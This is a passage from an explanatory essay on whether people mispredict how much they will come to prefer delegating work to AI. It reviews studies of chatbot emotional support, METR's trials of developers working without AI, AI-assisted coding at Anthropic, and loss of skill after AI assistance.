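Yu and colleagues chose the method for the first two tasks, so inertia may have been weaker in their study than when people choose to use AI themselves. Some participants did describe something like inertia, including one who said, "I was already using the chatbot." But inertia should also have made people who had just worked alone more likely than the control group to keep working alone, and they were not. Perhaps doing two tasks alone had no effect because people do such tasks in their heads every day.

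Another possibility is that switching itself is costly. In *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences*, Ashby and Teodorescu (2019) had 131 people choose repeatedly between two options and charged some of them for each switch. The charge made people repeat their choices more often, including bad ones. Among those who had stopped switching by the later rounds, everyone who could switch for free had settled on the better option, compared with about 80% of those who had to pay.

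People in Yu and colleagues' study could easily stop using AI, since they could type an answer in the box above the chat window. Storm's research also counts against the idea that people keep using a tool because stopping is inconvenient. UC Santa Cruz's *the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016) reports that the effect persisted even when continuing with Google meant getting up from a sofa and using a slow old iPod. Ruth's situation is different, because going back means facing months of unread catalogues.

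People may also have come to believe that AI was faster. After the final two tasks, those who had begun with AI agreed less strongly than those who had begun alone that it was faster to do such tasks alone, although participants overall still agreed. The two groups' beliefs about effort did not differ measurably. Both users and non-users of AI often gave speed as the reason for their choice. However, Yu and colleagues asked about speed only after people had chosen, so some may have adjusted their opinion to fit their choice.

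Using AI strengthens people's mistaken belief about how long it takes, which is odd because they could have timed it. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse effort with time, so two minutes of easy work seem shorter than they are. If so, Ruth could use an AI for months without noticing that it was slow.

These explanations are hard to tell apart within one session but should lead to different behaviour over weeks. The predictions below are inferences from each explanation and, for comparison, from a change of taste.

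| Explanation | Over weeks of using AI | After a break from the task | What would bring people back to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Does not build up much | Mostly disappears | Having to do a task or two alone |
| Cost of switching | Stays the same unless going back gets harder | Disappears if both methods then take equal effort to start | Making it easier to start alone |
| Wrong belief about speed | Lasts until people time both methods | Remains | Showing people the actual times |
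| Change of taste | Builds up gradually | Fades slowly | Repeated practice |

Only a change of taste would be relevant to projection bias, and a researcher would still need to know whether people had foreseen it. If Ruth kept using the AI out of inertia, one Monday without it might be enough for her to start ordering by hand again. A wrong belief about speed could last as long as a change of taste, so a long-lasting carryover would not by itself show that tastes had changed. The researcher would also have to tell people the true times and see whether they still chose AI.

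Some evidence covers longer periods, though not with tasks like these. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful with each successive session, whichever version they used. A growing preference for AI could therefore come from a rising opinion of it, with no loss of interest in working alone. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people used AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. They became more attached to it and more satisfied with it, but did not report becoming measurably more dependent on it. If every session had the same effect as the two tasks in Yu and colleagues' study, and the effects added up, people would probably notice after five weeks. But people can be poor judges of their own dependence, and talking to an AI about feelings is different from asking it to do arithmetic.

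### How to test for projection bias

Yu and colleagues did not collect the three numbers needed to calculate α. They also asked for preferences only from people who had not just used AI in the experiment, so they cannot show whether people's current habits influence their predictions.

The forecasts and the behaviour need not come from the same people. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) asked workers how much more of a tedious task they were willing to do, after varying how much they had already done. Other people who had also worked on the task then guessed the workers' answers, and their guesses leaned towards their own current tastes. Researchers could adapt this by having some people use AI and others work alone, then asking both groups to predict how often a third group would choose AI. If those who had just used AI predicted more AI use than those who had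 worked alone, they would be projecting their own tastes onto others, as the mug owners did when they guessed what buyers would pay.

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* is the better model for studying people's forecasts about themselves. Over seven weeks, 100 people repeatedly chose how many dull transcription tasks to do, immediately and on later dates, for various wages. They chose 4% to 12% fewer tasks when asked just after working than when asked just before, as one would expect if people project their tiredness onto the future. The researchers also measured present bias separately and found that people chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks for the same day than for any later date.

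A similar experiment with AI could ask people before and after each session how many of next month's tasks they would want to do themselves, then let them choose that month. It would need to run for weeks, since a preference measured straight after using AI may soon pass. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in short experiments that people who had just shared their feelings with an AI were more willing to do so again. Because this effect might also have been temporary, the study followed people through a month of daily use.

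## How a month of ChatGPT use changed whom people wanted to talk to

The month-long study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* tests whether using an AI makes people want to use it more, even if they would not have chosen to use it. The study concerns whom people want to talk to about their feelings, which is very different from ordering books.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

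The researchers first ran two short experiments, one with GPT-4o and the other with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant recalled a strong emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. About two-thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner and told them whether it was an AI or a human. The pair chatted by text for five minutes. Human listeners and the AI received the same instructions to be supportive.

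Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a human. The difference also appeared among people who had first asked for a human.

The paper's counts of who asked for what suggest that five minutes with a person changed more minds than five minutes with an AI. Of the people who talked to an AI, 67.7% had asked for one to begin with, and that share hardly rose afterward. Of those who talked to a human, 62.2% had asked for an AI, and that share fell by about 17 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since the first question was about a chat with another participant that day and the second was about a future talk with a stranger. If delegation works the same way, having to do a task by hand once might change Ruth's mind more than another week with the AI would.

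### Four weeks with ChatGPT

For the longer study, the researchers worked with OpenAI and analysed 981 people who had been asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the same study, gives examples. The personal group received a daily prompt, such as to ask ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group discussed subjects such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. The open-ended group could talk about anything.

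On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
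| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The researchers also compared the groups' final answers after adjusting for whether people had chosen AI at the start. The odds of choosing AI were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. For someone who would have had a 20% chance of choosing AI after a month of non-personal conversations, an odds ratio of 3.03 means a chance of about 43% after a month of personal ones, which is roughly double rather than triple. The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. They were also lower in the open-ended group, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

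Even in the personal group, far more people chose a human than an AI at the end. But this group's answers changed more than the non-personal group's, and a prior liking for confiding in chatbots does not readily explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the topics. Using AI in a way they had not chosen changed what people said they wanted. So if Ruth prefers the AI in February, that doesn't necessarily mean she disliked the catalogues all along.

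No group went without AI, so the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9% may partly reflect the time of year or news about AI. The non-personal group fills much of this gap, because its members used ChatGPT daily over the same month and their preferences hardly changed. Their results also count against the idea that people simply got used to turning to ChatGPT, since a month of talking to it about history and technology did not make them want to tell it their troubles. By analogy, letting an AI handle the book orders would not necessarily make Ruth want it to handle her accounts too.

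A more worrying problem is that the groups differed from the start. On the first day, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. Dropout may explain it. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, mainly because the others had missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to give up if they had to do it every day. The odds ratios adjust for people's starting preferences, but those who stayed in the personal group may also have been the most likely to warm to AI.

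The outcome was also self-reported. The researchers did not track whom participants turned to when they next had a problem. After a month of daily prompts about their lives, some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers were looking for.

### A change of taste or a better opinion of the AI

People who confided in ChatGPT may have come to prefer it without their tastes changing, because it offered more of what they already wanted from a listener than they had expected.

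In the five-minute experiments, people rated the AI's emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale after the conversation than they had expected, and they also found it less judgmental than expected. After talking to an AI, people who had asked for a human rated its support as highly as people who had asked for an AI had rated it before their conversation.

People who talked to a human felt less judged than they had expected, by 1.23 points on average, which may be why many of them no longer wanted an AI. Before the conversations, beliefs about judgment had been one of the two best predictors of whether people asked for a human or an AI. Their choice could therefore have changed even if they disliked being judged as much as before. But people who had asked for a human and got one found their partner 0.69 points less supportive than they had expected.

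This kind of learning differs from projection bias because nobody can foresee which way it will go. Ruth can know that she tends to get used to things, but in October she can foresee only that the AI may surprise her. If she knew it would turn out better than she thinks, she would already think better of it.

The share of people choosing AI in the month-long study could also have risen even if their opinions of it had been right on average. Three-quarters of them did not choose AI at the start and could switch to it if ChatGPT was better than they expected, while only the remaining quarter could switch away if it was worse. In the short experiments, however, people underestimated AI on average.

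Nobody asked participants to forecast their preferences, but suppose the personal group had predicted on the first day that 37.4% of them would choose AI at the end. That is halfway between the 31.6% who chose it that day and the 43.2% who chose it at the end, so the formula would give an α of 0.5. This would roughly measure projection bias if their tastes had changed, but if they had only learned how good ChatGPT was, it would measure how much they had underrated it.

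Some details of the month-long study fit learning better than a growing habit. About 43% of the personal group's conversations were about emotional support, compared with fewer than 10% of the open-ended group's, yet the share choosing AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group. A growing habit would probably have produced a much larger difference, whereas a few good conversations might be enough to change someone's opinion. However, the open-ended group may have had other personal conversations that the researchers' software classified differently.

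Fang and colleagues report that people spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and that this hardly varied over the four weeks. If people had been acquiring a taste for these conversations, some might have started talking longer. This is only weak evidence that they weren't acquiring one, because the researchers asked for five minutes and many people probably stopped then.

At average levels of use, the personal group also reported slightly less emotional dependence than the open-ended group, even though its preference for AI rose more. The study measured dependence by asking people whether they felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed without it. These results suggest that people can come to prefer an AI without feeling that they need it.

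Researchers could separate taste from learning by first giving everyone enough experience with the AI that they had little left to learn about it. They could then randomly assign half to keep using it and half to stop, and compare what the two groups wanted a month later. A second comparison after everyone had taken a long break would also help, because a habit should fade while most knowledge of the AI should remain. Neither test would work well if the AI changed in the meantime.

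### Five weeks of use and a year afterwards

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports the five-week experiment mentioned earlier. In the summer of 2024, the researchers asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to one of four AI systems about personal matters, such as stress, health or a difficult relationship. A comparison group of 60 people used the internet and AI as they normally would. Both groups answered the same questions every week.

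Ratings of attachment to AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the comparison group. Self-rated dependence rose by about 9% and 10%, respectively. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on dependence, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the month-long ChatGPT study. The difference between the groups could plausibly have been anything from 12 percentage points in one direction to 10 in the other. The questions also covered problems such as excessive use, withdrawal and loss of control. Ruth could have none of these problems and still prefer to leave the orders to the AI.

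One item in the final survey came closer to measuring delegation. In the group assigned to talk to AI, 35% agreed that they relied on it for important decisions or advice, compared with 27% of the others. The difference in average answers was not statistically significant.

Participants' comments suggest that both learning and changes in taste were involved. Of 59 people who came to see the AI as more empathetic and said its emotional intelligence met or exceeded their expectations, 22 had expected it to have little or none. One person wrote that they had realised ChatGPT gave "genuinely good life tips", which is an example of learning. The same person cried when saying goodbye to it at the end of the study and wrote, "I'll deeply miss them." That sounds more like a change in taste, since they had previously used ChatGPT only for a podcast and to look things up.

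A year later, researchers surveyed 114 of the original 149 participants again. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* reports no reliable differences between the two groups in dependence, attitudes to AI or reasons for using it. Any effect of the five weeks had disappeared or become too small for a survey of this size to detect. The comparison group had also been free to use AI all year and may have caught up.

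The survey also found that average dependence across both groups, on a scale from 5 to 20, rose from 6.0 before the trial to 6.3 just after it and 6.9 a year later. In the year after the trial, motivation to use AI fell from 2.36 to 2.17 out of 4. Positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.90 to 3.65 out of 5 and negative ones from 3.54 to 3.17, so people's overall opinion of it had not clearly improved or worsened. A growing habit could explain why they depended on AI more while feeling less motivated to use it, but so could lost skill or a job that had come to require AI. The rise in dependence was small, and the average was still near the bottom of the scale.

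### More use with much the same preferences

A longer study gives some evidence that people can use AI more without changing what they want. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) resurveyed 530 people from 52 countries who had answered questions about AI in late 2023. By September 2025, the share using AI language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. When shown the few sentences they had each written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

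Fewer than half of the participants edited their statements when given the chance, and most of the edits were small, though people may find it easy to agree with something they wrote themselves. The researchers sorted the preferences in the statements into themes. Only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

The statements described how an AI should behave, and someone's views on that can stay the same while she loses interest in doing things herself. Ruth might want an honest and concise AI before and after she stops caring about the catalogues. The growing wish for personalised guidance could be an early sign of wanting to hand over more decisions, though someone can want good advice and still make up her own mind. The study is better evidence that AI use can rise sixfold without a comparable change in the preferences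 people express. Better systems and easier access could account for much of the rise.

### Growing comfortable with delegating a task

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, studied a situation closer to Ruth's. They built an AI agent that organises a series of talks by planning whom to contact, drafting emails and tracking replies. Ten people used it on two consecutive days to fill four dates with four simulated speakers. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting it handle the planning rose from about 5 before the first session to about 6.5 after the second. Their comfort with letting it write and send emails without approval rose from about 3 to 4.3.

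One participant expected to intervene less once the agent had shown that it could "consistently" get things right, which suggests learning. The agent also improved by saving participants' rules for handling speakers and adapting its drafts to their corrections, so it suited them better on the second day. Two days is also very little time for a taste to change, and no comparison group spent them organising the talks by hand.

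Participants became measurably more comfortable delegating only some kinds of email. They remained wary of letting the agent send messages to clear up a misunderstanding, and one explained that the plan and the rules usually didn't cover such cases. If people had simply been getting used to delegating, we might expect them to become more comfortable with these emails too.

Long and colleagues then had two organisers use the agent for three real events, over periods of four to twelve days. The organisers still had to approve everything it did, and the researchers collected comments instead of measuring comfort again. One organiser said the agent had saved a lot of time but wanted more practice in the simulation, because real speakers did things that the simulated ones had not. Ruth would also spend the winter correcting her AI's orders. By February its orders would suit her shop better than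 they had in October, so she would have a better reason to keep it even if she still liked the catalogues just as much.

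## Software developers asked to work without AI

The organisers in Long and colleagues' study used their agent for at most twelve days, but many software developers have worked with AI for more than a year. Since 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has twice paid some of these developers to do about half their tasks without AI. METR wanted to measure how much AI speeds people up, but the two experiments also give some evidence of how willing people are to go back to working without it.

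### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they could use it as much or as little as they liked. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

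The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

This result is about tools that are now old, and even at the time Becker, Rush and colleagues warned against applying it to smaller or less familiar projects, where AI might well have helped. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, though. Someone who is free to ignore a tool and knows how it affects her should never lose time by having it. Becker, Rush and colleagues think that the developers used AI too much because they overrated it, and many hours of experience did little to correct them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI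 would save them a chunk of time*, quotes one participant, Philipp Burckhardt, who conceded that AI "might not have helped me as much as I anticipated".

Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. That could be sensible even for someone who knew that AI slowed them down, because a task that takes 19% longer is no more tiring overall if each hour is at least 16% less tiring.

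All 16 developers had agreed to work without AI on about half of their tasks, for $150 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues noted that developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less likely to sign up.

### Harder recruitment in the follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools and paying developers $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported in February that 57 developers had taken part, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They supplied data on more than 800 tasks.

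Recruiting developers had become harder because a larger share said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Of the participating developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Another compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after becoming "more used to taking an Uber".

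The table shows how the option of using AI affected the time that tasks took in the two experiments.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was available | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, from the first trial (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, newly recruited (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

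METR believes the later figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were the most likely to be missing from the data. It considers the figures only very weak evidence of how much the benefit had grown.

Some press reports made the refusals sound far more common than they were. *Coders are refusing to work without AI* (2026) said that "most developers won't work" without AI, even on a limited number of tasks. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR had been unable to repeat its study because developers refused to take part. METR did run the experiment. It considered the resulting speed estimates unreliable, but wrote that the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. The 30% to 50% of developers who held back some tasks may have submitted many others. At least ten of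 the original 16 developers agreed to take part again, giving up AI for half their tasks at a third of their earlier pay.

### Why developers turned down unaided work

METR attributes the increase in refusals and withheld tasks mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR paid $50 an hour, so doing such a task unaided would have earned this developer $1,000 instead of $100. Turning down $900 for 18 more hours of work is reasonable for anyone who values an hour at more than $50. At the first trial's rate of $150 an hour, the extra hours would have earned $2,700, and the developer might have accepted.

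A developer whose tastes had not changed could have agreed to the first trial and refused the second, because AI had become faster and the pay had fallen. METR thinks the lower pay probably contributed to refusals.

The developers may have been wrong about how much time AI would save them. Participants in the first trial would also have said they wanted to use AI because it saved time, and they were mistaken. The follow-up cannot show whether developers had since become better at judging this, because it has no times for the tasks they withheld.

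Some of what developers said sounds more like taste. The developer with the 20-hour tasks expected to find it painful if METR ruled out AI. Another, who had taken part in the first trial, was "torn" about joining the second because "I really like using AI!" The remark about Uber seems to describe a habit, but someone who had never grown used to Uber might still prefer it for crossing a city because it is faster than walking. Taking an Uber to go two streets would be stronger evidence of habit.

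In METR's first trial, developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI before they learned which way they would have to do it. If developers made the same predictions for the tasks they withheld, METR could check whether they were holding back even those on which they expected AI to save no time. A wish to save time would not explain this, although a preference for easier work might.

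The refusals could also have increased without anyone changing their mind. METR recruited most of the second group from different projects, at a time when AI agents were spreading among open-source developers, so it may have approached more people who had never wanted to work unaided. To show that individuals had become less willing, METR would need to follow the same people, and it had only 16 from the first trial. Ten of them returned, and they were probably more willing than the full 16, because anyone who had completely lost interest in unaided work would have had little reason to come back.

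### The case for staying with AI

A developer who refuses to go back to working without AI may be making the right decision, and the evidence for this grew stronger during 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that had adopted AI at different times. They found that both coding assistants and more independent coding agents increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for revision. A developer may therefore be right to keep using AI for her own sake, even though it can mean more review work for her colleagues.

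AI tools have also continued to improve. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Working without AI therefore means giving up more than it used to. Nobody in the pilot had to do so, which avoids the problem of refusals but leaves the pilot with no evidence about people's willingness to go back.

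Few people at Anthropic seem to write much code by hand any more. The Decoder (2026) reports that the company's leadership estimated Claude wrote more than 90% of its code, and quotes an employee who had written none for about five months. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic gave a similar figure for September. Its developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implied that coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic could achieve.

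METR later examined Anthropic's progress from the inside. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Its estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

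Anthropic sells Claude and is not a typical employer, but similar evidence comes from another AI company. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied contributions to the code of OpenAI's Codex. In a small but growing share of cases, one person's contributions from a single day would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, partly because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

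How much a developer would lose by going back to working without AI also depends on which tasks she would then do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes the effect of AI on the tasks people did before they had it, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. A developer thinking about going back may imagine doing all her current tasks by hand, including some she took on only because AI made them quick. Without AI, she would drop those tasks and do others.

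A METR survey suggests that AI increases technical workers' speed much more than the value of their work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had affected their work. The median estimate was a threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on how METR worded the question. A developer who judges by speed may therefore be right to keep using AI but still overestimate how bad it would be to stop. These figures are self-reported, and the developers in the first trial had been wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

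A developer who is right to keep using AI may still have misjudged, when she started, how much she would want to go back to working without it.

### Failed plans to use AI less

De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked 119 software practitioners to imagine arriving at work to find they had no access to AI tools. Of these, 45 described slower or harder work, and 35 expected little or no effect. Only a few expressed emotion, using words such as "tedious" or "draining". The researchers describe the practitioners' relationship with AI as "habitual and preferential rather than compulsive".

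Someone who answers "little effect" may not be content to work unaided. One person said that being without AI would not affect them much because they would wait until it was available again.

The multiple-choice answers were more worrying. On most of the ten questions about behaviour associated with addiction, more than half of practitioners chose "often" or "very often". One commonly reported behaviour was planning to rely less on AI and failing to follow through. If these reports are accurate, many practitioners had made a plan like Ruth's and not kept to it.

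Projection bias is not the most natural explanation for these failures, because someone who repeatedly plans to use AI less evidently still wants to, at least when she makes the plan. She is more like Ruth, who puts off the catalogues until next Monday or gives in whenever she sits down at the shop counter. A deadline at work could also lead her to use AI despite her plan, and that might be the right choice that day.

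It is also unclear how literally to take the answers. Most practitioners said they often planned to increase their use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with often planning to reduce it. They may have had different tasks in mind, or some may have tended to answer "often" whatever the question. De Souza Santos and colleagues intended the survey to explore the range of experiences, not to estimate how common each one is. They recruited mainly through an online platform that pays research participants, and did not follow anyone over time.

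### The forecast that nobody recorded

METR's follow-up nearly provides the evidence needed to test for projection bias. METR offered developers who were used to working with AI money to do real work without it. But nobody had asked these developers beforehand how willing they expected to be to work without AI. The forecasts in the first trial were about how long tasks would take.

Suppose METR had asked each of the 16 developers in March 2025 how much extra hourly pay they would want for working without AI, and how much they expected to want a year later. In an invented example, they want $10 extra in 2025 and $50 extra in 2026. If rational addiction is correct and nothing unforeseen happens, they would have predicted $50. With projection bias, they would have predicted $30 if α is 0.5 and $10 if α is 1.

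How many tasks developers kept for themselves in 2025 would also have been informative. Those who foresaw that they would lose their taste for working without AI, and who minded, could have kept some from the start, while those with projection bias would have kept too few.

Improvements in AI would make these answers hard to interpret. Suppose that $15 of the $40 increase comes from a change of taste and $25 from progress in AI that nobody expected. A developer who foresaw her change of taste perfectly would have predicted $25, which is $10 plus $15. The formula would then give (25 − 50) / (10 − 50), or about 0.63, although her true α is 0 because her only mistake was failing to predict progress in AI.

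Researchers could reduce this problem by asking developers how much extra pay they would want in a year's time to work without AI on a task where it saved no time. When the year was up, they could offer the developers such tasks. Faster AI would have little effect on the answer, but lost skill could still change it, so the researchers would also have to test how well the developers worked unaided.

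METR's 2026 survey contains some of the data such a study would need. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR calls this weak evidence. It had an AI model estimate salaries from participants' employers and locations, and some participants said they would give up more than their entire estimated pay. Employees also have little reason to pay for tools that mainly benefit their employers.

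Participants also forecast how useful AI would be. They thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027. Someone could predict this correctly without knowing how they will feel about working without AI.

METR suggests that a future survey could actually take away some participants' AI tools for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. It also wants to survey the same people again. If it did both, and asked how much people expected to want their AI tools a year later, it could obtain all three numbers in the formula. But participants in the first survey had already been using AI for programming for 19 months on average, so their forecasts would be more like the one Ruth made in December, when she was used to the AI, than the one she made in October. To study forecasts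 like her October one, METR would need people who were just about to start delegating, and few software developers are likely to be in that position now.

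## Lost skill and the cost of taking a task back

A developer who tries working without AI after two years of using it may go back to it because she finds the work duller than she remembers. She may also go back because she has become worse at the work, even if her tastes haven't changed.

In the worked example, Ruth's taste changed while her skill stayed the same. If her skill had declined instead, she would still like the catalogues as much as ever in February, and with her old skill she would be £10 a week better off ordering by hand. But she has not followed the new titles, so her first order would earn £25 less than it would have in October. Each week of practice removes a fifth of the remaining shortfall. Ordering by hand would earn her £15 less than using the AI in the first week and £10 less in the second, and would not earn her more until the sixth. By then she would be £34 behind,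 and she would be ahead overall only after twelve weeks.

Ruth should go back to doing the task herself if she expects to run the shop for years, but she will keep using the AI indefinitely if she decides each Monday by considering only the week ahead.

A researcher who asked only how much Ruth valued placing the February order by hand would see the figure fall from £10 to −£15. If Ruth had predicted £10, the formula would give an α of 1, even though she had predicted her tastes perfectly. The researcher could ask whether she would place this week's order by hand if somebody else covered any losses. If she said yes, lost skill was the obstacle.

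Predicting lost skill also takes different knowledge from predicting a change of taste. Ruth would have to judge how fast her feel for the market fades and how fast it returns with practice. In December she can tell that she no longer misses the catalogues, but because she isn't choosing books, she has no way to notice that she would choose the wrong ones. She might foresee losing interest and still assume she could pick the work up again within a week.

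### A quarter of an hour with AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. They took AI away from participants and measured how well the participants then worked and whether they tried at all.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems for about 13 minutes. A randomly chosen group had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given the AI each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the window disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, and people could press a button to skip a problem.

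The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and some improvements. The third, with 201 people, used reading passages from practice material for an American college entrance test. Participants did five problems with or without AI, then three alone. The table shows the results for the final three problems, after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or could not do the basic task.

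| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped significantly more in the first and third, but the difference in the second was not statistically significant.

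The skip rates bear more directly on whether people want a task back. There was no penalty for a wrong guess, so someone who skipped had decided that the problem was not worth an attempt. Ability also affects skipping, because people are more likely to skip what they find hard. But skipping doesn't fully explain why the AI group solved fewer problems, because it also did worse on the ones it attempted. In the first experiment, it solved about 71% of those, compared with 83% for the control group.

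The first experiment probably exaggerates both effects. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. The check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more people who were poor at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone first did alone. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, and the gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

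Liu and colleagues suggest that the overall result for skipping in the second experiment was weak because people used the AI in different ways. Of the people who had the AI, 61% said they had mainly used it to get direct answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. People who had mainly asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

People chose how to use the AI, so they were not randomly assigned to the groups in this comparison. The groups had scored about equally on the three easy problems, but that may not have been enough to detect differences between them. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI had worked alone, like the control group, but they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. People who asked for answers may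 likewise have cared less from the start.

It is also doubtful that anyone lost a skill in a quarter of an hour. The AI group may instead have lacked a warm-up. Many of its members had practised on few or no similar problems, while the control group had just practised on a dozen. Those who asked for answers did worse on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, but two of the three final problems took more steps.

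Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the skipping. After seeing AI finish a problem in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels like more effort. Each use of AI would then make the next more attractive, much as a growing habit stock does. People who don't work alone may also never find out what they can do. That would strengthen the tendency to overestimate the effort of unaided work, which Yu and colleagues found.

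Both explanations would be bad news for someone planning to take a task back, but the experiments tested neither. The researchers measured skipping immediately after the AI disappeared, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even an hour. Some people may have been annoyed to lose the AI. Ruth, by contrast, chooses when to go back, and she can return to her catalogues the next morning.

### Doctors after routine use of AI

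A study of colonoscopies in Poland covers a longer period and doctors who were already experts. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can help spot them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely.

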